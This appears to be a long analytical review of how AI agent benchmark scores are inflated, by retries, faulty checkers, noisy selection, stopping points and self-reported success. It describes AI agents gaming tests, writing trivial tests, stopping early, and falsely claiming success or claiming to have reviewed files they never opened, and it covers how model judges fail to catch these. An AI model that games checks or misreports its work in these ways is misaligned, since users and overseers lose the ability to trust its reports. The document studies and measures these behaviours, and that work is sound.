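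Their argument for HealthBench is weaker. The scorer's errors were large, with a standard deviation of 0.239 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, but they raised scores about as often as they lowered them, so McFadyen and colleagues expect them to cancel out. They would in an average, but keeping the best of several scores favors answers that were scored too high. If three equally good answers had independent, normally distributed errors of this size, the highest score would be about 0.2 too high on average. The actual errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which reduces the effect, but some of the HealthBench gain may still be noise.

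Readers often can't tell whether a published score involved retries. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 28 didn't report how many submissions a run could contain, and the other 33 all allowed one submission.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

The inflation is worse when the program that checks submissions makes mistakes. Suppose each try is correct with probability 0.2, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones. The agent gets ten tries, and the run ends at the first acceptance.

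On each try, the agent gives a correct answer that the checker accepts with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer that the checker accepts with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The checker therefore accepts 28% of tries and rejects 72%. The probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.72¹⁰, or about 0.04, so about 96% of runs end with an accepted answer. Only 0.2/0.28 of the accepted answers, or about 71%, are correct, so the true success rate is about 69%.

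Iyengar proves the general formula. If a is the probability that a try is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all, the probability of ending with a correct answer after at most N tries is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, this approaches a/s, and no number of tries can raise it further.

| Maximum tries | Runs accepted | Runs correct | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
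| 1 | 28.0% | 20.0% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 62.7% | 44.8% | 17.9 |
| 10 | 96.3% | 68.8% | 27.5 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 71.4% | 28.6 |

With a perfect checker, ten tries would produce a correct answer in 89% of runs. The faulty checker therefore also causes some failures, because accepting a wrong answer ends a run that might have succeeded later.

An evaluator will report a success rate of 96% if the checker that ends the runs also calculates the score, but 69% if a better scorer grades the accepted answers.

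Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe this problem in models that write code. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then used the thorough tests to judge whether it was correct. One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would never have seen such errors if they had also used the original tests to judge correctness.

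In one study, accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. As a result, some weak models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, even with unlimited retries.

The risk of accepting a wrong program also grew with each rejection. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model of easy and hard tasks, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B. About 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves these 87% of the time. It solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first try, the chance of a correct program is 56%, and the chance of a wrong one that gets accepted is 11%. Most easy tasks are solved on the first try, so a task that reaches a third try has a 97% chance of being hard. On that try, the chance of a correct program falls to 15%, and the chance of a wrong one that gets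 accepted rises to 21%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third try does more harm than good on average.

In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was at most five for all four models in the main comparison. False acceptances increased much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

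Later work has mostly confirmed the argument and extended it to other checkers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that most studies of repeated sampling still assume an accurate checker. Iyengar repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 17 models and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar's percentages are shares of wrong programs that were accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues' are shares of accepted programs that were wrong, so both findings can hold. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, that share is about 15%. A checker's error rate for one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

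Asking the checker again doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar looked at eight language models that judged answers to a set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. A majority vote over nine judgements accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single judgement. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the share of wrong answers accepted fell by about a quarter with voting.

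False acceptances do the most damage on hard tasks, where correct answers are rare. If only 2% of tries are correct, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept more than two wrong answers for every right one. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of tries among many problems when a checker confirms each success. Choosing the next unsolved problem based on a related model's past results raised the share solved on the hardest problem set from 14% to 27%. The benefit almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers.

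### The case for allowing retries

A single try on a small budget can make an agent look less capable than it is. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that scores from restricted budgets can lead decision-makers to underestimate both agents and their risks. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest tasks first. About 8% of UK AISI's short cybersecurity challenges were solved only after the agent had used at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

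The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. UK AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models in the analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to about 14.

These results are a good reason to allow large budgets, but a large budget doesn't require correctness feedback. An agent with one submission and 50 million tokens can test its work thoroughly before submitting it. The two changes also help on different benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by extending the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens, compared with 14.4 points from allowing further submissions.

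The case for feedback depends on whether the agent would get it in real use. In cybersecurity it often would, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and can usually try again. A pass@k score with feedback is then a sensible estimate of the threat, and a score based on one submission would be too low. Scoring with feedback also makes sense for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where such a check already exists, and less so for open-ended expert questions. UK AISI likewise expects smaller gains from extra computing where feedback is absent, late or unreliable.

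Software is a harder case because engineers do try several fixes for a bug and test each one. UK AISI uses this comparison to justify multiple attempts in react(). But engineers don't usually have the tests that decide a benchmark score. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests that expose the bug generally come from the same change that fixed it. An engineer facing the Sphinx bug for the first time would have had the project's existing tests and any new ones they wrote, and an agent with a single submission can already use both.

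## Which moment of the work is scored

An agent that can submit only once still chooses which version of its work is scored. A patch for the Sphinx bug might be wrong at step 20, right at step 30 and wrong again at step 50, so the agent passes only if it stops while the patch is right.

### Work that continues after the fix

Cim and colleagues measured how often this happens. They saved the patch after every step of a run and later ran the benchmark's own tests on each distinct version. The agents got no feedback from these tests, so the measurement couldn't influence them. The study covered five models on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages) and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

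If the first correct patch appears at step F and the agent stops at step S, the termination lag is S − F. The table gives results for the two models in the main experiments. The medians cover solved runs only.

| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct patch (median step) | 30 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
| End of run (median step) | 48 | 54 | 95 | 108 |
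| Steps after the first correct patch (median share) | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Runs that had a correct patch but ended with a wrong one | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Tasks solved if every run stopped at its first correct patch | 44.2% | 24.2% | 58.9% | 52.2% |

Newer commercial models also kept working after they had solved the task. On SWE-bench Verified, the median share of steps taken after the first correct patch was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

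Agents spent about half to two-thirds of these extra steps on checks, such as running the project's tests or writing new ones. These checks may be worthwhile, because an agent that can't see the hidden tests doesn't know that its patch is correct. But further edits can break a correct patch, as Laguna-XS.2 did in 39% of the SWE-bench Multilingual runs that had one. It repaired the damage in about four out of five of those runs. A step limit that fell between the break and the repair would have turned a success into a failure.

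### Scoring the first correct patch

The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it. Laguna-XS.2 solved 48% of the Multilingual tasks. Those successful runs were 92% of the runs that ever had a correct patch, so about 52% of all runs (48/0.92) had one at some point. An evaluator who stopped each of those runs when it had a correct patch would report a score about four points higher, even though the model would have written the same code up to then.

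Scoring a run at its ideal stopping point adds points that depend on tests a user doesn't have, as does crediting the best of several submissions. Cim and colleagues legitimately use this stopping point to calculate how much work an agent could save, but reporting the score at that point as a success rate would be misleading.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, found five runs in which an agent wrote a patch identical to the project's official fix and then destroyed it. All five patches passed the full set of tests. Of the 914 failures the researchers classified, they labeled 363 as cases where the agent reached the right code and then lost it. In most of these, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived. In the other 97, an earlier edit shared more than half its tokens with the official fix. A patch can meet either criterion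 and still be wrong, so 363 is not a count of runs in which the agent solved the task and then lost the solution.

Kim and colleagues had to know the official fix to recover the five patches. They also tried a method that relies on agreement between parallel runs instead of the official fix. With this method, GPT-5's success rate rose by 3.0 points, though the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). If the gain is real, it belongs in the score, because a user could follow the same procedure.

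### The best of several noisy scores

Some agents can see a score while they work. For example, an agent that builds an image classifier can set aside some labelled images as a validation set, test each version of the classifier on them, and keep the version that scores highest.

Suppose every version is really 70% accurate, but the validation score comes out as 65% or 75% with equal probability. With one version, the average score is 70%. With two versions, the better score is 75% three-quarters of the time, so it averages 72.5%. With four versions, it averages 74.4%. An agent that stops at the first 75%, or after four versions, gets the same average with less work, though the accuracy is still 70%.

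The general reason is that the highest score is never below the score of the version that is really best, and is sometimes above it. If X₁ to X_k are the scores of k versions, and each score is right on average, then

E[max(X₁, …, X_k)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[X_k]).

The two sides are equal only if the same version always comes out on top.

If k versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score is too high by σ × κ_k on average, where κ_k is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. With 100 validation examples and a true accuracy of 70%, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The best of four versions will therefore score about 74.7% on average,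 and the best of 16 about 78.1%.

Usually some versions really are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varies between versions with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the winner's average lead over the typical version is

κ_k × √(s² + e²),

and the real share of that lead is s²/(s² + e²). Suppose s is 3 points, e is 4 points and there are four versions. The winner will appear to be about 5.2 points better than average, of which 1.9 points are real and 3.3 are luck.

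These examples assume that each version's error is independent. When an agent tests every version on the same validation set, the versions share some of the error. An unusually easy set, for instance, raises every score and doesn't affect which version wins. Hu and Tang therefore separate the shared error from the error that differs between versions, since only the differing error creates this bias.

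The bias affects the score that the agent can see. If the evaluator tests the chosen version once on fresh data, the result is right on average, however many versions the agent tried.

### How large the gap is

Hu and Tang tested the theory on Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a selection set. With 16 questions in that set, the final visible score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

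Sometimes none of the apparent improvement showed up in held-out accuracy. When a newer Qwen model started from instructions that were already good and used 16 questions, it appeared to gain 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another. Its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second.

Prompt optimisers, programs that search for better instructions, have the same problem. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used one called GEPA to improve an agent that researches questions and writes reports. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks used for selection. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain less than half as large. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an optimiser called SkillOpt raised the visible score on a question-answering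 task from 0.620 to 0.776, while the held-out score fell by about three points. On a set of mathematics problems, however, the visible score rose by six points and the held-out score rose by 3.6.

In these studies, a program ran the search and decided what to keep. Machine-learning research agents come closer to judging their own work. Researchers usually test them on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) gave agents 24 hours on each of 22 competitions. At the end, each agent submitted the solution with its highest validation score.

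Judged by its validation scores, AIDE, a widely used agent, seemed to win medals more often as the day went on, but its real medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues also calculated that choosing the final solution by test score instead would have raised the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

No agent could gain all of those points by choosing better, because test scores are noisy too and the highest of many partly reflects luck. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, also note that noise makes part of the gap unavoidable. They measured the gap in percentile points, based on the share of human competitors that an agent beats. When the agent chose among solutions from many separate short sessions, its choice fell 6.8 points short of the best one available, compared with 1.9 points in a single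 session lasting the full 24 hours. They suggest that an agent in one long session keeps using the same validation procedure, which makes its scores easier to compare.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of explanation directly. When agents designed their own validation and reported their own scores, their real performance peaked early and then declined, as in the earlier study. The researchers then took over the scoring, using one fixed set of hidden examples to score every version and another to make the final choice. The agents saw their scores but not the answers.

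The decline disappeared with the fixed hidden sets, where the average percentile rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. With self-reported scores, it had gone from 56.8 to 56.3. Making the final choice with untouched examples instead of the ones that had guided the search made little difference, so the agents hadn't simply fitted their solutions to the first set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the earlier decline on lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, including a bug that produced perfect validation scores whatever the split. An agent can therefore use a score to guide its search for days without harm if the score is consistent and the answers stay hidden.

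An agent can also have a lot of work left after it gets a perfect visible score. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), agents write software for engineering simulations and can test it on public cases. GPT-6.1 Sol got full marks on the public cases for 22 tasks, but averaged 67.0 out of 100 on the held-out cases for the same tasks. The held-out cases involve different physical conditions and may be harder, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

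Some evaluations don't keep a separate held-out score. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes a harness in which the agent can run the official scoring program any number of times and see the score it prints. The run is judged on its best submission, so the result includes any luck in that submission's score.

Repeated improvement can still produce work that generalizes to new settings. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can invent better machine-learning methods, compared each agent's first proposal with its final submission. For most models, the performance gap between ordinary test settings and deliberately unfamiliar ones shrank from the first proposal to the final submission.

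### Easy tests

A coding agent that can't see a score can create one by writing its own tests. Fu describes this pattern in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, based on training and evaluating large agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, and declares the task done as soon as they pass. The agent hasn't covered unusual cases, and its work doesn't meet the real requirement.

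Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a high score. In the behaviour Fu describes, the agent guesses how strict the scorer will be and does just enough to pass, without changing the evaluator's tests or hard-coding the expected answers. The account is a practitioner's observation without counts, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of training methods, produced a related behaviour in a controlled experiment. A model wrote test cases for a short programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. It earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for code that passed them. Neither reward depended on whether the tests covered the whole problem.

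With ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise its total reward, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to satisfy. For example, the tests might all have the same correct answer, so a program could pass by always returning it. The model earned high rewards, but its code did badly on held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues then trained the model so that it couldn't benefit in the second step from having made the tests easy in the first. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the held-out tests.

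The experiment shows how counting a self-written test towards a score can inflate that score. Every run had exactly two steps, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about stopping. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer at first, to leave room for improvement.

In most coding benchmarks, the agent's own tests don't count toward its score. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding model, includes guidelines for spotting tests that can't fail. According to the guidelines, such a test almost never changes the official result. It can still mislead the agent about whether to stop.

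Even a genuine test pass is weak evidence that an agent's patch is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test that the agent ran itself in each of 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The patch was correct 72% of the time when the agent had run the file or module that contains the benchmark's hidden tests, and 60% of the time when it had run only a script of its own.

*FeatureArc* (2026) reported a weaker relationship in a benchmark where agents add features to a program in stages. It compared attempts at the same stage of the same task and found that 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's last self-test had passed, compared with 47.9% when it had failed. If the agent had failed the previous stage, an attempt with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time, presumably in part because the earlier mistake was still in the code.

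One reason is that an agent writes its misunderstandings into its tests. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test for its email software that put a command's arguments in the wrong order. It then changed its code to match the test, although the official specification was in its workspace. Existing tests can miss errors too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found 184 failed requests in which the agent claimed success and its last test run had passed. In 93 of them, that run used the project's own test suite.

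### When stopping early lowers the score

If the score comes from hidden tests, an agent that stops at the first encouraging sign usually lowers its score, because it gives up the chance to find its remaining mistakes.

Stopping early lowers scores most clearly on long research tasks. With fixed hidden evaluation, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents averaged the 60th percentile after three hours, the 72nd after 24 and the 76th after 72, so an agent that stopped after three hours would have scored 16 points lower than one that used all 72. Brilliantov and colleagues avoid this loss with a harness that prompts the agent to continue whenever it ends its turn during the 24-hour run. Fu also reports that a crude loop that forces the agent to keep working helps a lot.

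Stopping early lowers the score less on ordinary bug fixes. *Done, But Still Working* found that, among runs that passed a self-test, 25% to 34% had a wrong patch when they first passed, and only 2% to 6% later replaced it with a correct one. Most of the other runs with a wrong patch would have failed anyway, so stopping at the first passing test would have saved time and lowered the score only slightly.

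More time also doesn't help much if the agent keeps checking its work against the same mistaken idea. In *Multi-step SWE*, successful and failed sessions by the same model on the same step lasted about equally long. The main difference was how the agent checked its work. In successful sessions, for example, it compared its program's output with an independent implementation's. In one failed session, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Two public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests.

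## When the agent reports that the task is done

An agent that stops too early loses points if hidden tests decide the score, but its run counts as a success if the evaluator accepts the agent's report that the task is done.

Suppose an agent really solves a share p of its tasks. It claims success on a share a of the tasks it solved and on a share f of the tasks it failed. Its claimed success rate is then

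claimed rate = p × a + (1 − p) × f.

A success rate based on an agent's own reports can be too high or too low. If an agent solves 70% of its tasks and reports all of those as done, along with half of the tasks it failed, it will appear to solve 85%. If it instead reports only nine in ten of its successes and none of its failures as done, it will appear to solve 63%.

### False success in customer service

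*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the environment's state shows that it is not, such as when an agent reports that it booked a flight but the database contains no booking.

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of *τ²-Bench*, where a program checks the final state of the environment against the required one. Advani then searched the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, was ambiguous.

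A person who read 200 of the labelled runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The method is still rough, because the phrases don't show which action the agent meant. An agent that truthfully confirmed one refund and forgot another could count as a false success.

The last column of the table shows the success rate an evaluator would get by accepting every claim, assuming that agents claimed all their real successes. Ambiguous messages count as no claim.

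| Domain | Runs | True success rate | Failures with a false claim | Claimed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 78.1% | 45% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 77.8% | 47% | 88.2% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 89.1% | 3% | 89.5% |

The 47% for retail is a share of failed runs. Agents failed 895 of the 4,029 retail runs and falsely claimed success in about 420 of them, or roughly one in ten of all retail runs. Counting those runs as successes raises the success rate from 78% to 88%. An evaluator who relied on claims would also miss most of the difference between domains. The actual success rate was 11 points higher in telecom than in retail, but the claimed rates are only about one point apart.

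In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the phone, so a false claim is easier to catch. Advani suggests this may be why false success is so rare there, but treats it as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain and produced just 15 false successes. The kind of task may also matter. Wang and colleagues note that 20 of the 114 telecom tasks require a transfer to a human, and Advani counts the phrases for such a transfer as an admission.

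The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Two agents that each solved 70% of their tasks but made false claims at these rates would appear to solve 74% and 94%.

### What the percentages are shares of

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. There, the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the analysis doesn't depend on the wording of a message. The agent reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status.

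This figure leaves out many runs. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, so their status did not indicate how the task had gone. But an agent that always reports success is the worst case for an evaluator who accepts agents' claims. In the other two designs, 1,042 runs ended without a status. If all of them failed, the share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success drops from 76% to 49%.

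Even so, the claimed success rate was far too high. Across 3,510 runs of the two designs, the agents wrote "success" in 2,014, and 1,425 of those claims were false. On the same assumption, the claimed success rate was 57% and the actual rate was about 17%. The runs used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Newer models still make many false claims when they control robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 simulated tasks, such as using a balance to find a fake coin. A run doesn't end when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent has to recognise that it has finished.

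| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims of completion that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended with a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |

For Claude Opus 5.5, the 26.0% and the 82.1% are both measures of the same false claims, the first as a share of all claims and the second as a share of all failures. The three figures imply true success rates of about 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for GPT-6 Astra. If the claims had been accepted, the reported rates would have been about 25 and 20 percentage points higher.

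Some runs end without the agent reporting whether the task is done. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another test of robot control, this happened in 69 attempts that reached a budget limit. The benchmark keeps these separate from wrong assessments because nobody knows what the agent would have reported.

### Claimed and verified success

Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, compared agents' claimed success with verified success. In each of 35 tasks, an agent had to install a software analysis tool, such as a bug finder, and run it on a real project. After the agent claimed success, a researcher re-ran its set-up and checked whether the output contained real results about the right project.

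The table gives the claimed rate followed by the verified rate, in per cent. The claimed rates are averages over three runs of each task, but the verified rates come from one run, so a small gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference.

| Agent | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100 / 9 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 57 | 87 / 63 |
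| ExecutionAgent | 30 / 40 | 63 / 54 | 50 / 57 | 86 / 77 |
| AnalysisAgent | 77 / 54 | 97 / 75 | 94 / 91 | 97 / 94 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, Mini-SWE-Agent claimed success on every task but succeeded on only 57%. Its claimed success rate was slightly higher than that of AnalysisAgent, which the researchers had built for these tasks, but its verified success rate was 34 percentage points lower.

The agents often stopped after weak evidence of success. Some ran the tool's help command, saw that it worked and declared the task done. Others analysed a toy file instead of the project.

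Some agents also failed to recognise their successes. ExecutionAgent's claimed success rate was below its verified rate with two of the four models. In one case, Mini-SWE-Agent correctly found three warnings in the program curl, but an outdated status message led it to conclude that its environment had failed.

AnalysisAgent can't stop until a language model judge accepts its evidence. In a single pass through the 35 tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the judge lowered verified success from 89% to 69% and claimed success from 97% to 77%. The judge helped the agent complete more tasks, but the claimed rate was eight points above the verified rate with or without it.

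### Reports of work the agent did not do

An agent can also misreport its work, whether or not the result is correct. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies overclaims, which are reports of work that the agent's record shows it did not do. For example, an agent might say it read a file that it never opened.

The OverclaimBench test consists of five review jobs. In one, the agent has to decide whether a payments service with 221 files is ready for release. In another, it has to check 240 files of mathematical proofs. The files fit in every model's context window, and nothing stops the agent from reading them.

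Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. A program checked which files had appeared in the agent's tool results, and counted a file as touched if the results included even one line found in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files.

| Review and report | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
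|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Incomplete, and the report admits it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and the report leaves it out | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, but the report claims a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the last two rows misleading. These reports account for 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs. A user who assumed a review was complete unless the agent said otherwise would count 87% of the reviews as complete, when only 32% were.

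Every model gave a misleading report for more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The type of misleading report varied by model. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but in another 65.9% it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each job. When agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% when they touched every file. They probably missed more because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, and only 1.8% of the others. When agents admitted a gap, they missed even more defects, at 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

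In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, extra agents that take on part of the work. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 30% of all runs, although their share of the incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

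In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from conversations in which developers used coding agents for real work. They found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Some of these were small errors, such as a wrong count of files, so the 37% doesn't measure how often agents falsely reported success.

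They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, which the tests didn't check, so the change the user wanted to update was still out of date.

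### Why model judges accept false claims

Evaluators often ask a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. If the judge relies on the agent's own report, it will repeat any mistake in that report.

Advani gave five models about 95 false successes and 105 genuine ones from *τ²-Bench* and used AUROC to measure how well each model could tell the two apart. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64, and giving it the full task specification didn't help.

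Confident language seems to be part of the problem. Four of the five judges did better when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The judges also rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. But even without the closing message, the judges did little better than guessing, so the language can't be the whole explanation.

Advani reports that judges did badly on AppWorld too, with an AUROC of at most 0.54, but that result is hard to interpret. The test contained 100 false successes and 100 admitted failures, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5.

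Simple detectors, which are small statistical models that learn which words and word pairs are common in false successes, did better on *τ²-Bench*. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data, but this fell to between 0.67 and 0.70 when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse. A detector also needs verified examples to learn from, so it can't replace the check that produced them. On AppWorld, the best detector reached 0.95, but it only had to separate false claims from admitted failures, a difference the status field already records.

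People who review the 10% of *τ²-Bench* runs that the detector ranks as most suspicious will catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they review will be false alarms. Advani's comparison with 13% for the best judge is unfair, because the published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the detector's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could catch only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it allows a fairer comparison, with 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge.

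Advani's judges were also older models. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each work report along with the record of the work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 79% of the claims it flagged were among those the annotators had marked. With guidance on the common kinds of false claim, these figures rose to 87% and 91%. The task differs from Advani's because the judge checks individual statements against a detailed record, but the results suggest that a capable judge with the right evidence and instructions can catch most false reports.

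A judge that hasn't seen the history of the run may also help. Bai and colleagues showed such a judge the final images that the robot's agent had already received. The judge recognised 70% of Claude Opus 5.5's false claims of success and 81% of GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge was the same model. These figures don't show how many genuine successes the judge would have rejected.

A model judge can make a success rate too low or too high. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that missed successes because the change wasn't visible on the screen or because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot. The judges also accepted failures because the final screen looked right or because they overlooked a condition such as "cheapest".

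### Progress reports before the end

Some harnesses use an agent's progress reports to decide whether the run should continue, and Wang and colleagues tested how accurate these reports are. They had agents handle the telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* and end each message to the customer with one of four labels. The first two labels meant that the agent had not changed anything yet, the third that it had made a change but still had work to do, and the fourth that no work remained. The researchers worked out the correct label from the state of the environment. They couldn't tell the first two stages apart, so they accepted either label for either stage.

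The table shows the share of correct labels for four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The two older models were usually wrong in the middle of a task. Most of their wrong labels were for a stage that had already passed, which understated the models' progress. Only a minority of these labels marked the task as complete too soon.

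GPT-6 Astra always identified the current stage correctly mid-task, but when the task was complete, it reported completion only about half the time. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also much more accurate mid-task than at the end. When any of the three models was wrong at the end, it named an earlier stage. In those cases, a harness that stopped only when the agent reported completion would keep it running after it had solved the task.

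This under-reporting may arise partly because the agent and the benchmark define "completed" differently. Outside the tasks that end with a transfer to a human, there were 42 points where the environment was already in the required state but the customer hadn't yet confirmed it, and GPT-6 Astra reported completion at none of them. Waiting for the customer's confirmation is reasonable in a real support call, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

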